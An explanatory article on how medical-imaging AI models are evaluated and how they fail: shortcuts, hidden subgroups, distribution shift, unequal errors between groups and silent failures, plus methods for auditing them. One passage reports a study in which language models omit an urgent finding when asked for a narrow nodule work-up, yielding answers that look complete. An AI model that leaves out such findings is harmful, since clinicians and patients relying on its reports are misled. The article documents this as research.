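# Machine-learning diagnosis in medical imaging: finding hidden failures and pairing models with clinicians

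## What imaging models do and how their accuracy is measured

Machine-learning diagnosis in medical imaging uses software that has learned from example images to find disease in new ones. The images may be X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans, mammograms or ultrasound. The software, or *imaging model*, takes an image and returns a finding, a score or a draft report. The clinician who interprets the image, usually a radiologist, is the *reader*. Hospitals install imaging models hoping to catch disease that readers overlook, get to urgent cases sooner and get through more scans with the same staff. According to an article in Knowable Magazine, the average human error rate in diagnostic imaging is 3 to 5 percent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

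### From labelled images to a score

A developer starts with a large set of labelled images. The label may apply to the whole image, such as whether a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) is present, or it may be an outline that a radiologist drew around a tumour. The model is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in pixel values and, in the simplest case, outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Before training, the weights are mostly random, so the output is meaningless.

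Training penalizes wrong outputs. If the network returns a number p for a diseased image, a standard penalty is −ln p; for a healthy image it is −ln(1 − p). A diseased image that gets 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, and one that gets 0.2 adds 1.61. The training program calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty, shifts all the weights slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of images. After many passes through the training set, diseased images mostly get high numbers and healthy ones low numbers. The developer then runs the finished model on test images not used in training, because a network of this size can partly memorize the images it trained on.

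This procedure doesn't specify what a pneumothorax looks like. Any feature that correlates with the label lowers the penalty, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a sign of disease.

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of disease only if someone has checked that about 80 in every 100 patients with that score have the disease, and then only for patients like those in the check. Without that check, the scores still rank patients from least to most suspicious. To turn a score into a yes or no, the manufacturer or the hospital has to pick a threshold. Scores at or above the threshold count as positive, and lower scores count as negative.

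Suppose a model scores seven chest X-rays. The three patients with a pneumothorax get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four without one get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model detects two of the three cases and raises one false alarm. At 0.35, it also detects the third case but still raises the false alarm. At 0.65, it raises no false alarm but misses the third case again. No threshold classifies all seven patients correctly, because one patient without a pneumothorax has a higher score (0.6) than one patient with a pneumothorax (0.4).

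### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. At a threshold of 0.5, the model above has a sensitivity of two in three and a specificity of three in four. Moving the threshold generally raises one and lowers the other. A model that called every scan positive would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

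The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. The seven X-rays make twelve such pairs, and the diseased patient has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

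Researchers like the AUC because it lets them compare models without choosing a threshold. A clinic has to choose one, and even a model with a high AUC can produce many false alarms at that threshold. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a prostate MRI study in which 61 readers assessed 360 examinations with and without a model's help. The readers graded their suspicion out of 5, so the same measures apply to them as to a model. Their AUC was 0.882 without help and 0.916 with it. But when a grade of 3 or more counted as positive, specificity was 46.7% without help and 50.1% with it, so roughly half of the examinations without significant cancer were classed as positive. Sensitivity at that threshold was 94.3% without help and 96.8% with it. For a cancer, sensitivity that high may well justify the false positives, but the AUC alone doesn't show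 this tradeoff.

### What counts as the truth

Calculating any of these figures requires deciding which patients really had the disease. The evidence a study uses to decide this is its *reference standard*. For a suspected cancer, the standard is usually a biopsy. Doctors seldom biopsy patients whose scans look clean, so researchers follow those patients, often for a year or more, to see whether a cancer appears. Many findings on chest X-rays have no tissue to examine, so researchers use a CT scan of the same patient or the majority view of a panel of radiologists. The cheapest and weakest option is the original written report, which software converts into labels.

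The choice of reference standard limits what the test can reveal. If the standard is wrong in 5% of cases, a flawless model will appear to be wrong in those cases. Worse, a model that has learned readers' habitual mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them, as long as the same sort of reader supplied the standard.

### Why a positive call means less when the disease is rare

Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition and ask how often the model's call matches it. A doctor with a positive call on the screen needs to go the other way and ask how likely it is that this patient has the disease. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is:

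PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, 30% have the disease, as might happen in a specialist clinic where other doctors refer likely cases. In the second, 0.6% have it, which is about the order of magnitude in breast-cancer screening.

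| Per 10,000 people | 30% diseased | 0.6% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 60 |
| Correct positive calls | 2,700 | 54 |
| People without the disease | 7,000 | 9,940 |
| False positive calls | 700 | 994 |
| All positive calls | 3,400 | 1,048 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 5% |

The model is the same in both columns, but about four in five of its positive results are correct in the clinic, compared with about one in twenty in screening. Knowable Magazine explains that any test for an uncommon disease will produce many false positives because so many of the people tested don't have the disease. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5% to bring the positive predictive value in screening up to even 50% at the same sensitivity.

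Plain accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is nearly useless when disease is this rare. The model in the table is right 90% of the time in both groups, but a program that called everyone healthy would be right for 99.4% of the second group while missing every case.

Predictive values from test sets can be misleadingly high because researchers often include a larger share of patients with disease than a clinic would see. In a reader study by Lee and colleagues, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also describes, 60 of 120 chest X-rays contained a malignant nodule. Finding 60 nodules in a natural mix of patients would have taken far more images. But at a prevalence of 50%, the 90/90 model would have a predictive value of 90%, which is higher than it would achieve in any screening programme. A change in prevalence does not by itself alter sensitivity or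 specificity, though both can still shift if the new patients' disease is earlier or harder to see.

### Types of product

Commercial products differ more in how they use the underlying network's output than in the network itself. Detection software marks spots on the image that might be nodules, for example, and the reader accepts or rejects each mark. Diagnostic scoring assigns a number, such as a risk of cancer, to a lesion or a whole examination. Worklist triage moves scans with a suspected emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, towards the top of the reader's queue. In many screening programmes, two readers each judge every mammogram, and in independent second reading the model replaces one of them. Report drafting uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce prose for the radiologist to correct. The most autonomous software reports some scans without a reader.

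The harm from the same error depends on how the model is used. When a triage model misses a brain haemorrhage, a reader still examines the scan, but later than the patient needed. When software reports on its own, a miss may go uncorrected until the patient falls ill. In one simulation in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, triage cut the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the system had a safeguard against it.

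Reports drafted by a model are hard to score with these measures because one draft may make a dozen claims (no fracture, heart slightly enlarged, a small nodule on the left). An evaluator has to score each finding separately and decide how much a wrong location or size should count.

### How many there are, and how many are in use

The most heavily studied public record is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized for sale. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorization records dated from September 1995 to December 2025. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them, or 76.5%. Of all the records, 331 date from 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year up to 2014. Golshani founded GigHz, which develops radiology reporting software, as the company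 disclosed when it publicized the study (GigHz, 2026). This commercial interest hardly matters for a count of public records. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, downloaded the list separately and got the same overall and radiology totals. With another six months of data, Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them in radiology.

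These counts include more than distinct diagnostic models. A new version of an old product can get its own record, and merging versions reduced Alshahrani's 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices. The entries also include 399 for scanners and similar equipment with built-in AI, which may only clean up the image. Lee and Youn could identify the type of imaging for only 629 of the 1,094 radiology records. CT was the most common (200), followed by ultrasound (124) and MRI (109), while mammography accounted for 44. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,016 authorizations by function and found that products that take measurements were the most common. For Europe, *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* found 222 radiology products on a vendor-supplied register in August 2024, 213 of them certified.

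Authorization is also weaker evidence of benefit than it may sound. About 96% of the FDA records came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared up to early December 2025. The researchers could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and three had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They searched one literature database and the trial links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some trials, but they would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding. For devices that generate text or images, the rules are not yet settled, and in August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comment on how to assess them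 before and after sale.

Authorization is not the same as adoption, as Lee and Youn note about their own count. Surveys are the best sources on adoption. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from 2,203 hospitals' survey answers that 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI of some kind that year, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*; 58% used it to pick out features on scans and 11% to draft reports. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that, among 215 members of the US-based Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had put cancer-detection AI into use.

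However, *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a 2026 guide for practising radiologists, describes widespread clinical adoption as still limited. Both can be true because these percentages don't measure the share of scans on which a model is used. A hospital that runs one triage tool on one kind of head scan can answer yes to a survey.

### Two questions for whoever has to trust one

A hospital could know a tool's sensitivity, specificity, threshold and reference standard, as well as the disease rate among its own patients, and still miss errors concentrated in one kind of scan. Knowable Magazine gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. If one patient in twenty moves, such a tool can still be right on 95% of all scans, and a test set that excluded blurred images would not reveal the problem.

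The usual reassurance is that a radiologist will also read the scan. In the same article, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, describes a hypothetical model that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%, and he expects the radiologist to catch some of the ones the model missed. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one nodule in 200. But the radiologist also has to keep a correct finding when the model disagrees, and defer to the model when it is right. Nina Kottler, a chief medical AI officer at a radiology technology company, says getting radiologists to do this reliably is "not necessarily easy".

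So anyone deciding whether to rely on an imaging model needs to know whether it can fail in ways its test did not show, and whether a clinician working with it catches those failures.

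## How models fail while their average accuracy looks good

Every reader makes scattered mistakes, and a colleague will often catch them. A *failure mode*, a recurring kind of error with a common cause, is more dangerous because it affects the same kind of patient every time. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all average over the patients in a test set, so they can hide a failure mode.

### Hidden subgroups

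Doctors usually treat a large pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and then order more X-rays to see whether the lung has re-expanded. So a research collection of "pneumothorax" images includes many X-rays of patients whose doctors had already found the pneumothorax.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) scored a standard network separately on chest X-rays with and without a drain, drawn from NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 images. The AUC was 0.940 with a drain and 0.770 without one, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), which studies the same question in a newer model.

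It's easy to see how one overall figure could conceal this. Later annotators marked a drain in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the collection's test portion, or 63%. If both AUCs use the same pool of images without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC is just their weighted average:

0.63 × 0.940 + 0.37 × 0.770 ≈ 0.88

The model's respectable AUC of 0.88 includes patients with drains, who already have a diagnosis and so gain little from an alert. The patients who need the alert are among the other 37%, and in that group the model ranks a collapsed lung below a normal one in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

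This is called *hidden stratification*, and the group without drains is a *hidden subgroup*, meaning a kind of case, not labelled in the data, on which the model does much worse than its average. The collection's labels record the pneumothorax but not the drain, so nobody could calculate the 0.770 until someone went back and looked at the images. A radiologist can see a drain, and can often see an untreated pneumothorax that the model missed, so could correct the individual case. The pattern is much harder to spot, because a radiologist who corrects three misses in a month has no particular reason to connect them with the absence of a drain.

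Commercial products also perform worse on some subgroups. In a study summarized by Consultant360, the fracture detector BoneView had a sensitivity of 92.0% and a specificity of 98.5% on frontal wrist X-rays, nearly the same as an experienced orthopaedic surgeon. Morton (2026), in *ECR*, reported on a different test of BoneView at the European Congress of Radiology, in adults with foot and ankle injuries. It matched specialist radiologists on most fractures but did worse on the most difficult ones, and the researchers advised particular attention to the midfoot. A hospital that bought the software based on the wrist results would not have known about this weakness.

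Readers can also struggle with difficult cases. Some fractures of the femoral neck, near the top of the thigh bone, are so faint that the first X-ray shows nothing definite and only a CT or MRI scan confirms them. A reader would have trouble catching the fractures that a model misses on such X-rays. Radiologists may not be better than models at finding femoral-neck fractures in general. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes a study in which a model called OccuNet outperformed both radiologists and emergency physicians at finding them on X-rays of the pelvis or hip.

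### Shortcuts

One explanation for the drain result is that the network partly learned to recognize drains, which very reliably accompany a pneumothorax. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease is called a *shortcut*.

Two older papers made the problem famous. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, a model can improve its predictions by recognizing the hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models from the first year of the pandemic. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their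 other images from another, and the models relied on differences between the sources, such as the markers that technicians place at the edge of the film. The models performed worse on images from new hospitals.

Those networks are small and old by today's standards, and models with broader training might not have the same problem. Pedersen and colleagues tested this on MedCLIP, a vision-language model whose developers trained it on several large collections of chest X-rays and reports. They left its image-processing network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, or *probes*, at successive depths. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in the NIH collection, and both pneumothorax and enlarged hearts in PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Spain. The final probe reached AUCs of 0.839, 0.875 and 0.905 respectively.

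For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is far smaller than the one from 2020, but it may be misleading. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without a pneumothorax by drain, so the "drain" figure seems to compare images that have a pneumothorax and a drain with images that have a drain but no pneumothorax. Because every image in that comparison is meant to have a drain, a model that relied entirely on drains would score only about 0.5. The drain labels are also unreliable. For images without a pneumothorax, they came from another network, and when the researchers checked five images themselves, three labelled "no drain" clearly showed one.

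The probes were meant to give more direct evidence. Boland and colleagues had earlier planted artificial shortcuts in training images. A small mark such as a red square raised a network's confidence in its later layers, while noise spread over the whole image raised it in earlier layers. Confidence on the NIH pneumothorax images rose late, as expected if the network was using the drain as a shortcut, but it also rose late on pneumothorax images with no drain. The edge of a collapsed lung is also a small local feature, so the late rise doesn't prove whether the network relied on drains.

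The images in PadChest come from two makes of X-ray machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. Healthy patients were spread about evenly between them, but 219 of the pneumothorax images used for training came from Philips machines and only 29 from Imaging Dynamics machines. The AUC was 0.801 among Philips images, 0.852 among Imaging Dynamics images and 0.875 overall. AUC is the share of pairs in which the model ranks an image with the condition above an image without it. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because about half of the pairs here mix the two machines. To reach 0.875, the model must have ranked a Philips pneumothorax above an Imaging Dynamics image without one at least 94% of the time, compared with 80% when both images came from Philips machines.

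The model did much better when the diagnosis could be predicted from the make of machine. The cause could be image noise, the letter "R" in the corner of the Imaging Dynamics images, or a difference in the patients sent to each machine, and Pedersen and colleagues don't claim to know which. The test set also had only 82 pneumothorax images. Still, a hospital with one make of machine should expect a result closer to 0.80 than to the headline 0.875.

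Readers can see a drain or a letter in the corner, but they can't see that the model relied on it, and they may not be able to see a scanner's noise pattern at all. While the shortcut gives the right answer, there is no error to notice. It becomes visible only when the shortcut and the disease don't occur together, for instance when the model reports a pneumothorax in a patient whose lung has healed but whose drain is still in place.

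### New hospitals, scanners and patients

Shortcuts are one reason why a model can do worse after a move to another hospital. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a difference between the images a model was built on and those it meets in use. A new hospital may have other scanners, other exposure settings and patients whose disease is at an earlier stage, and any of these can hurt a model that learned only genuine signs of disease. (Such differences can also develop over time at one hospital, which is a matter for monitoring.)

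SimonMed (2026), a US chain of outpatient imaging centres, took a vision-language model that drafts chest X-ray reports and trained it further on more than 150,000 of the chain's own examinations. The model had already been trained on more than 5 million pairs of images and reports. On consecutive patients from 143 centres, sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, which means the adapted model would miss about 19 of every 100 patients with a nodule, compared with about 37 for the original.

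The change of site may not explain all of that difference. Specificity fell by what the company calls a modest amount, without giving a figure, so part of the gain may have come from the adapted model reporting nodules more readily, whether or not they were present. Nodules also had the largest gain of any finding, and the source is a company's announcement of its own conference poster. But even if only half of the gain came from adapting to local images, the original model would have been missing about nine extra nodules per hundred for a reason that its developer's own test could not have shown.

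Choosing a better network doesn't seem to solve this. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Rafferty and Rajan, who tested models across four large chest X-ray collections and found that no design was consistently robust to a change of collection. The makeup of the data mattered more than the design. Local retraining isn't a dependable solution either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large general-purpose imaging models to particular tasks, and found no adaptation method that was consistently best. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had a confirmed test on independent outside data. For the rest, a buyer has little evidence of how the model would perform at a second hospital.

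The X-ray looks ordinary to a reader at the new hospital, who is used to images like it. If the software misses a nodule, the reader can catch the error by finding the nodule independently, but nodules are easy to overlook, which is a large part of why hospitals want the software.

### Unequal errors between groups of patients

Some patient subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age or ethnic background, are already in the records. A model can fail more often for some of these groups than for others, even though anyone with the data could have checked for the difference.

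In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray models more often labeled sick patients healthy when those patients belonged to groups that already get worse care. The rate was higher still for patients in two such groups, such as Hispanic women. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) linked these gaps to models using signs of a patient's demographic group as shortcuts in their predictions. Developers could correct for this on the original data, but the correction often failed to carry over to new hospitals, so distribution shift can reduce a model's fairness as well as its accuracy.

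More recent evidence is limited. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference in AUC between women and men for pneumothorax in the NIH collection, which had more than 1,200 positive test images for each sex. However, a model with equal AUCs can still miss disease more often in one sex. Suppose a model gives three sick men scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and all healthy men 0.3. Its scores for women are 0.2 lower, so three equally sick women get 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and healthy women get 0.1. The AUC is 1 for each sex because every sick patient scores higher than every healthy patient of the same sex. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model detects disease in all three sick men and misses it in one of the three sick women.

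To find a gap like that, researchers have to compare the groups' sensitivity at the threshold the clinic will use, or at least check whether a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of disease in both groups. When Pedersen and colleagues made the second check for pneumothorax in PadChest, the curves they plotted for women and men looked alike. But the test images included only 26 women and 56 men with the condition, too few to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

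No reader could notice this kind of failure from a single image, because an underdiagnosed woman's X-ray looks like any other missed case. The inequality is a difference in the rate of missed diagnoses between groups. A radiologist might suspect it after years with the same software, but someone would have to calculate the rates to confirm it.

### Silent failure

The harm these errors do depends partly on whether something prompts a second look. A wrong answer with a score near the model's threshold is at least recognizable as a close call. A *silent failure* is a wrong output given with high confidence, so nothing flags it.

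*Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference when one of a model's inputs is missing. Its example is a model that estimates the ejection fraction from an ultrasound video of the heart and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and a value of 40% or less points to a common type of heart failure. Almost every clinic can record an ECG, but many lack the equipment and skill for an ultrasound, so a model built on both may well run on the ECG alone.

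The method looks for patients whom the model put on the correct side of the 40% threshold when it had both inputs but on the wrong side when it had only one. A failure is loud if the new estimate, *f*, differs from 40% by less than a chosen margin, and silent otherwise. With a margin of 5 points, a patient whose true value is 35% and whose estimate is 43% is a loud failure, because a clinician could have a rule to recheck anything between 35% and 45%. An estimate of 55% for the same patient would be a silent failure, because the patient would look healthy and go home.

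In simulated data, 31% of the failures were silent when the ultrasound was missing and 32% when the ECG was missing. Losing the ultrasound reduced accuracy much more, but the resulting failures were no more likely to be silent. These percentages don't show how often failures are silent in real patients, because Bui and colleagues designed the simulated data to check that their method worked. They haven't yet published the loud and silent shares for real patients.

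They did measure overall errors on 245 real heart examinations:

| Inputs available | Average error in ejection fraction (percentage points) | AUC for a value of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound and ECG | 10.28 | 0.766 |
| Ultrasound only | 15.13 | 0.750 |
| ECG only | 18.57 | 0.693 |

In the middle row, the average error without the ECG grew by nearly half, but the AUC barely changed. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can shift every estimate in the same direction and keep nearly the same AUC while putting many more patients on the wrong side of 40%. An error of 18.57 points, the average with the ECG alone, is enough to make a healthy 55% look like heart failure. These results come from a single run at one hospital, and the model wasn't especially accurate to begin with.

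The same weakness affects models that take only one image. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP's probes were overconfident on all three tasks, meaning that a high score corresponded to disease less often than it should have. Hospitals usually can't look up whether a model they are considering has this problem. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies, and only 10 reported anything about whether the model's confidence could be trusted.

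With an ordinary X-ray, a reader can still overrule a model's confident wrong answer if the disease is visible and the reader looks for it. An error in the heart example is harder to catch, because there is no ultrasound to expose it and few clinicians could contradict an estimate of pumping function by looking at an ECG.

### General-purpose and vision-language models

Commercial fracture software has been tested on fractures, but general-purpose chatbots also accept X-rays, and their fluency on other medical questions can make them seem competent at reading images. Arab48, a news site, reported in October on a study in *Emergency Radiology* in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered yes or no to whether frontal X-rays of the wrist showed a fracture. GPT-5 missed 83 of 170 fractures (51.2% sensitivity) and raised false alarms on 59 of 200 wrists without one (70.5% specificity). Its accuracy was 61.6%,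 compared with 54% for a program that always answered "no" on the same images.

The researchers left out another 26 images on which GPT-5 gave no clear answer. They also tested only one prompt and one view of each wrist, with no patient history. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since replaced it, so the figures don't describe its current models. BoneView's 92.0% on wrists comes from different images, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. A specialist could have caught most of GPT-5's errors, since two orthopaedic surgeons had agreed on which wrists were broken. A patient or junior doctor who turned to the chatbot because no specialist was available would not have had that protection.

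A vision-language model can also answer without using the image. If a question mentions a 70-year-old smoker who is coughing blood, "suspicious mass" is a good guess even without the image. Such guesses can score well on examination-style questions, where the text often contains most of the clues. The wrist study avoided this problem by giving GPT-5 no text to guess from. A model that did not use the image would have answered "yes" equally often for broken and intact wrists. GPT-5 answered "yes" for 51% of the broken ones and 30% of the intact ones, so it used some information from the images, but not enough to identify fractures reliably. A reader who has the image open can check each claim in a drafted report against it, but a correct guess looks the same in the draft as a finding based on the image.

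In the last kind of failure, the model leaves out a finding it is able to report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and something more urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air can stop the heart. The scenarios were text, so the models didn't have to detect anything. Four models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time when Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, but often left it out when he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. He ran a similar test with images, pasting a yellow star or a faint disc onto pictures of the chest and asking the models to count the ribs.

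| Model | Mentioned the urgent finding when asked about the nodule | Mentioned the star when asked to count ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

When Shin asked the same models to describe everything in the picture, they mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases. In 69% to 75% of the scenarios, the two OpenAI models gave answers that contained a proper nodule work-up but omitted the urgent finding. They would have scored well on a test that graded only the nodule work-up.

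Newer and larger models varied in how often they reported the urgent finding in the nodule work-up. GPT-5 never mentioned it, although only nine pairs of its answers were usable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when Shin told it to report only the nodule. A model's general capability evidently doesn't determine whether it will report such findings, so a hospital would have to check the particular model it plans to use. Shin also had a second model check GPT-4o mini's narrow reports for dangerous omissions. The second model identified all 24 missing findings and raised three false alerts on 24 scenarios with nothing urgent to find.

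The models seem to have been merely following instructions when they were told to report nothing but the nodule. That explanation is less convincing for the request for a nodule work-up, because a radiologist who saw a tension pneumothorax while measuring a nodule would phone someone immediately. A stronger reason for caution is that the study is artificial. The scenarios came from templates, the pasted objects were not diseases, two of the twelve base pictures turned out not to be X-rays, and other language models did the marking. In a small pilot on real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but left it out when counting ribs, though the judges disagreed too often for Shin to quantify the effect.

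A radiologist may also miss an urgent finding that the model left out, even though it is visible on the scan. Shin's experiment copies a well-known study in which radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules, and researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla about the size of a matchbox. 83% of the radiologists did not notice the gorilla, and many of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

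## Searching for failures before a model is used

Most of the failures described so far were found because somebody looked for them. A hospital can run similar searches before it relies on a model, starting with a test on past patients and ending with a trial run on live cases. Some of these checks need only images and the model's answers, but others need the model's internals or its training data, which the hospital may never see.

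### Testing on outside and local patients

*External validation* means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than the site where it was developed. A hospital can run its own external validation by collecting past scans in the order they arrived, confirming the true diagnosis for each, and running the model at the threshold it will use in practice.

Good results on images from one outside hospital are weak evidence that a model will do well at another. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained a network on Stanford X-rays to recognize pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), then tested it on three outside collections. The AUC was 0.920 on the Spanish PadChest images, 0.835 on the NIH images and 0.787 on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. If that hospital had seen only the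 PadChest result, it would have expected a much better model. Label quality varies between collections, which may explain part of the spread.

Many developers don't report even one such test, as Phuntsho and colleagues found in their review.

The next step is to split the results by whatever the hospital records, such as age, sex, scanner and disease subtype. One template for this is *The medical algorithmic audit*, by Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues (2022). Auditors first list the ways a system might fail and how much harm each failure would do, then use the list to decide what to test.

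Halimi and colleagues split their NIH effusion results in this way. The AUC was 0.856 for women and 0.824 for men, between 0.832 and 0.863 across three age bands, and 0.827 or 0.845 depending on whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. None of these results would deter a buyer, yet the same test contained a group of images with an AUC of only 0.645, and splitting the results by recorded attributes did not reveal it.

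A subgroup audit can only test groups defined by attributes that somebody recorded. It also can't test every combination of those attributes, because five attributes with three values each make 243 groups, most of them nearly empty.

### Finding weak groups that nobody labelled

*Slice discovery* methods search for such groups automatically. A slice is a set of cases with something in common, and the methods look for slices in which the model is wrong unusually often. In 2022, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published Domino, an influential method that works from images. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended it to use written reports and scan records as well.

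The auditor first turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers calculated so that similar cases get similar lists. Liu and colleagues used BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on scientific images and their captions, to produce one list each for the X-ray, the report and the scan record, then joined the three. Because BioMedCLIP is separate from the model under test, an auditor can do this without access to the internals of a commercial product.

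The program then sorts the cases into clusters. Grouping by content alone would put similar X-rays together whether or not the model got them right, so Domino also takes account of the true label and the model's prediction. It looks for the clusters that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

where Sⱼ is a cluster, uᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. If γ is zero, only content counts. As γ rises, the program favours clusters whose members share the same label and the same prediction, such as "had a pneumothorax, model said no". Liu and colleagues set it to 10.

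A cluster of errors isn't much use until someone can say what the cases have in common. The auditor can do this by looking at the images, but Liu and colleagues automated the step. Their program compares the reports of misclassified cases with those of correctly classified cases that have the same diagnosis, and lists the words much more common in the reports of the errors.

The last step is to confirm the weakness on new cases, because a program that searches a few hundred images for bad clusters will probably find one by chance. If the suspicious word is "tube", the auditor needs to test the model on new X-rays with tubes and see whether it does badly on those too. Liu and colleagues check that each word matches the images in its cluster, but this doesn't test whether the failure will recur.

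To test the method, the researchers planted failures in small networks and then tried to find them. They trained one network on X-rays in which tubes and other devices were associated with *not* having a pneumothorax. Another, for detecting enlarged hearts, was trained on very few positive examples taken from the side. For a third, they mislabelled 30% of the abnormal frontal X-rays as normal. Each test set had 300 images, a fifth of them from the group where the failure was planted. The table gives the share of a cluster's ten most typical cases that came from that group. The bottom row gives the group's share of all the network's errors.

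| Information used for clustering | Device shortcut | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and scan record | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Scan record only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| No clustering | 47% | 30% | 67% |

For the device shortcut and the side view, someone looking through ten images would see more of the planted group than in a random sample of errors. Clustering by image gave no improvement for the wrong labels. The 91% is less impressive than it looks because the scan record includes which way the patient was facing, so an ordinary subgroup audit would have caught the side-view failure.

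The words were often more helpful than the clusters. "Tube" and "line" came up for the device shortcut and "lateral" for the side view. "Portable" came up for the wrong labels, which hinted indirectly at the frontal view because portable machines take frontal X-rays.

A real audit would be harder. The program formed up to five clusters in each round, and Liu and colleagues reported whichever best matched the failure they had planted. An auditor who doesn't know the failure in advance would have to investigate every cluster. The planted groups were also large. When the planted failure was wrong labels, the method did noticeably better as the group's share rose from 20% to 30% of the test set, so a subgroup of 2% could easily be missed. Recovering planted failures in small networks also doesn't establish that the method can find natural ones in a product a hospital might buy.

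### When the embedding hides the cause

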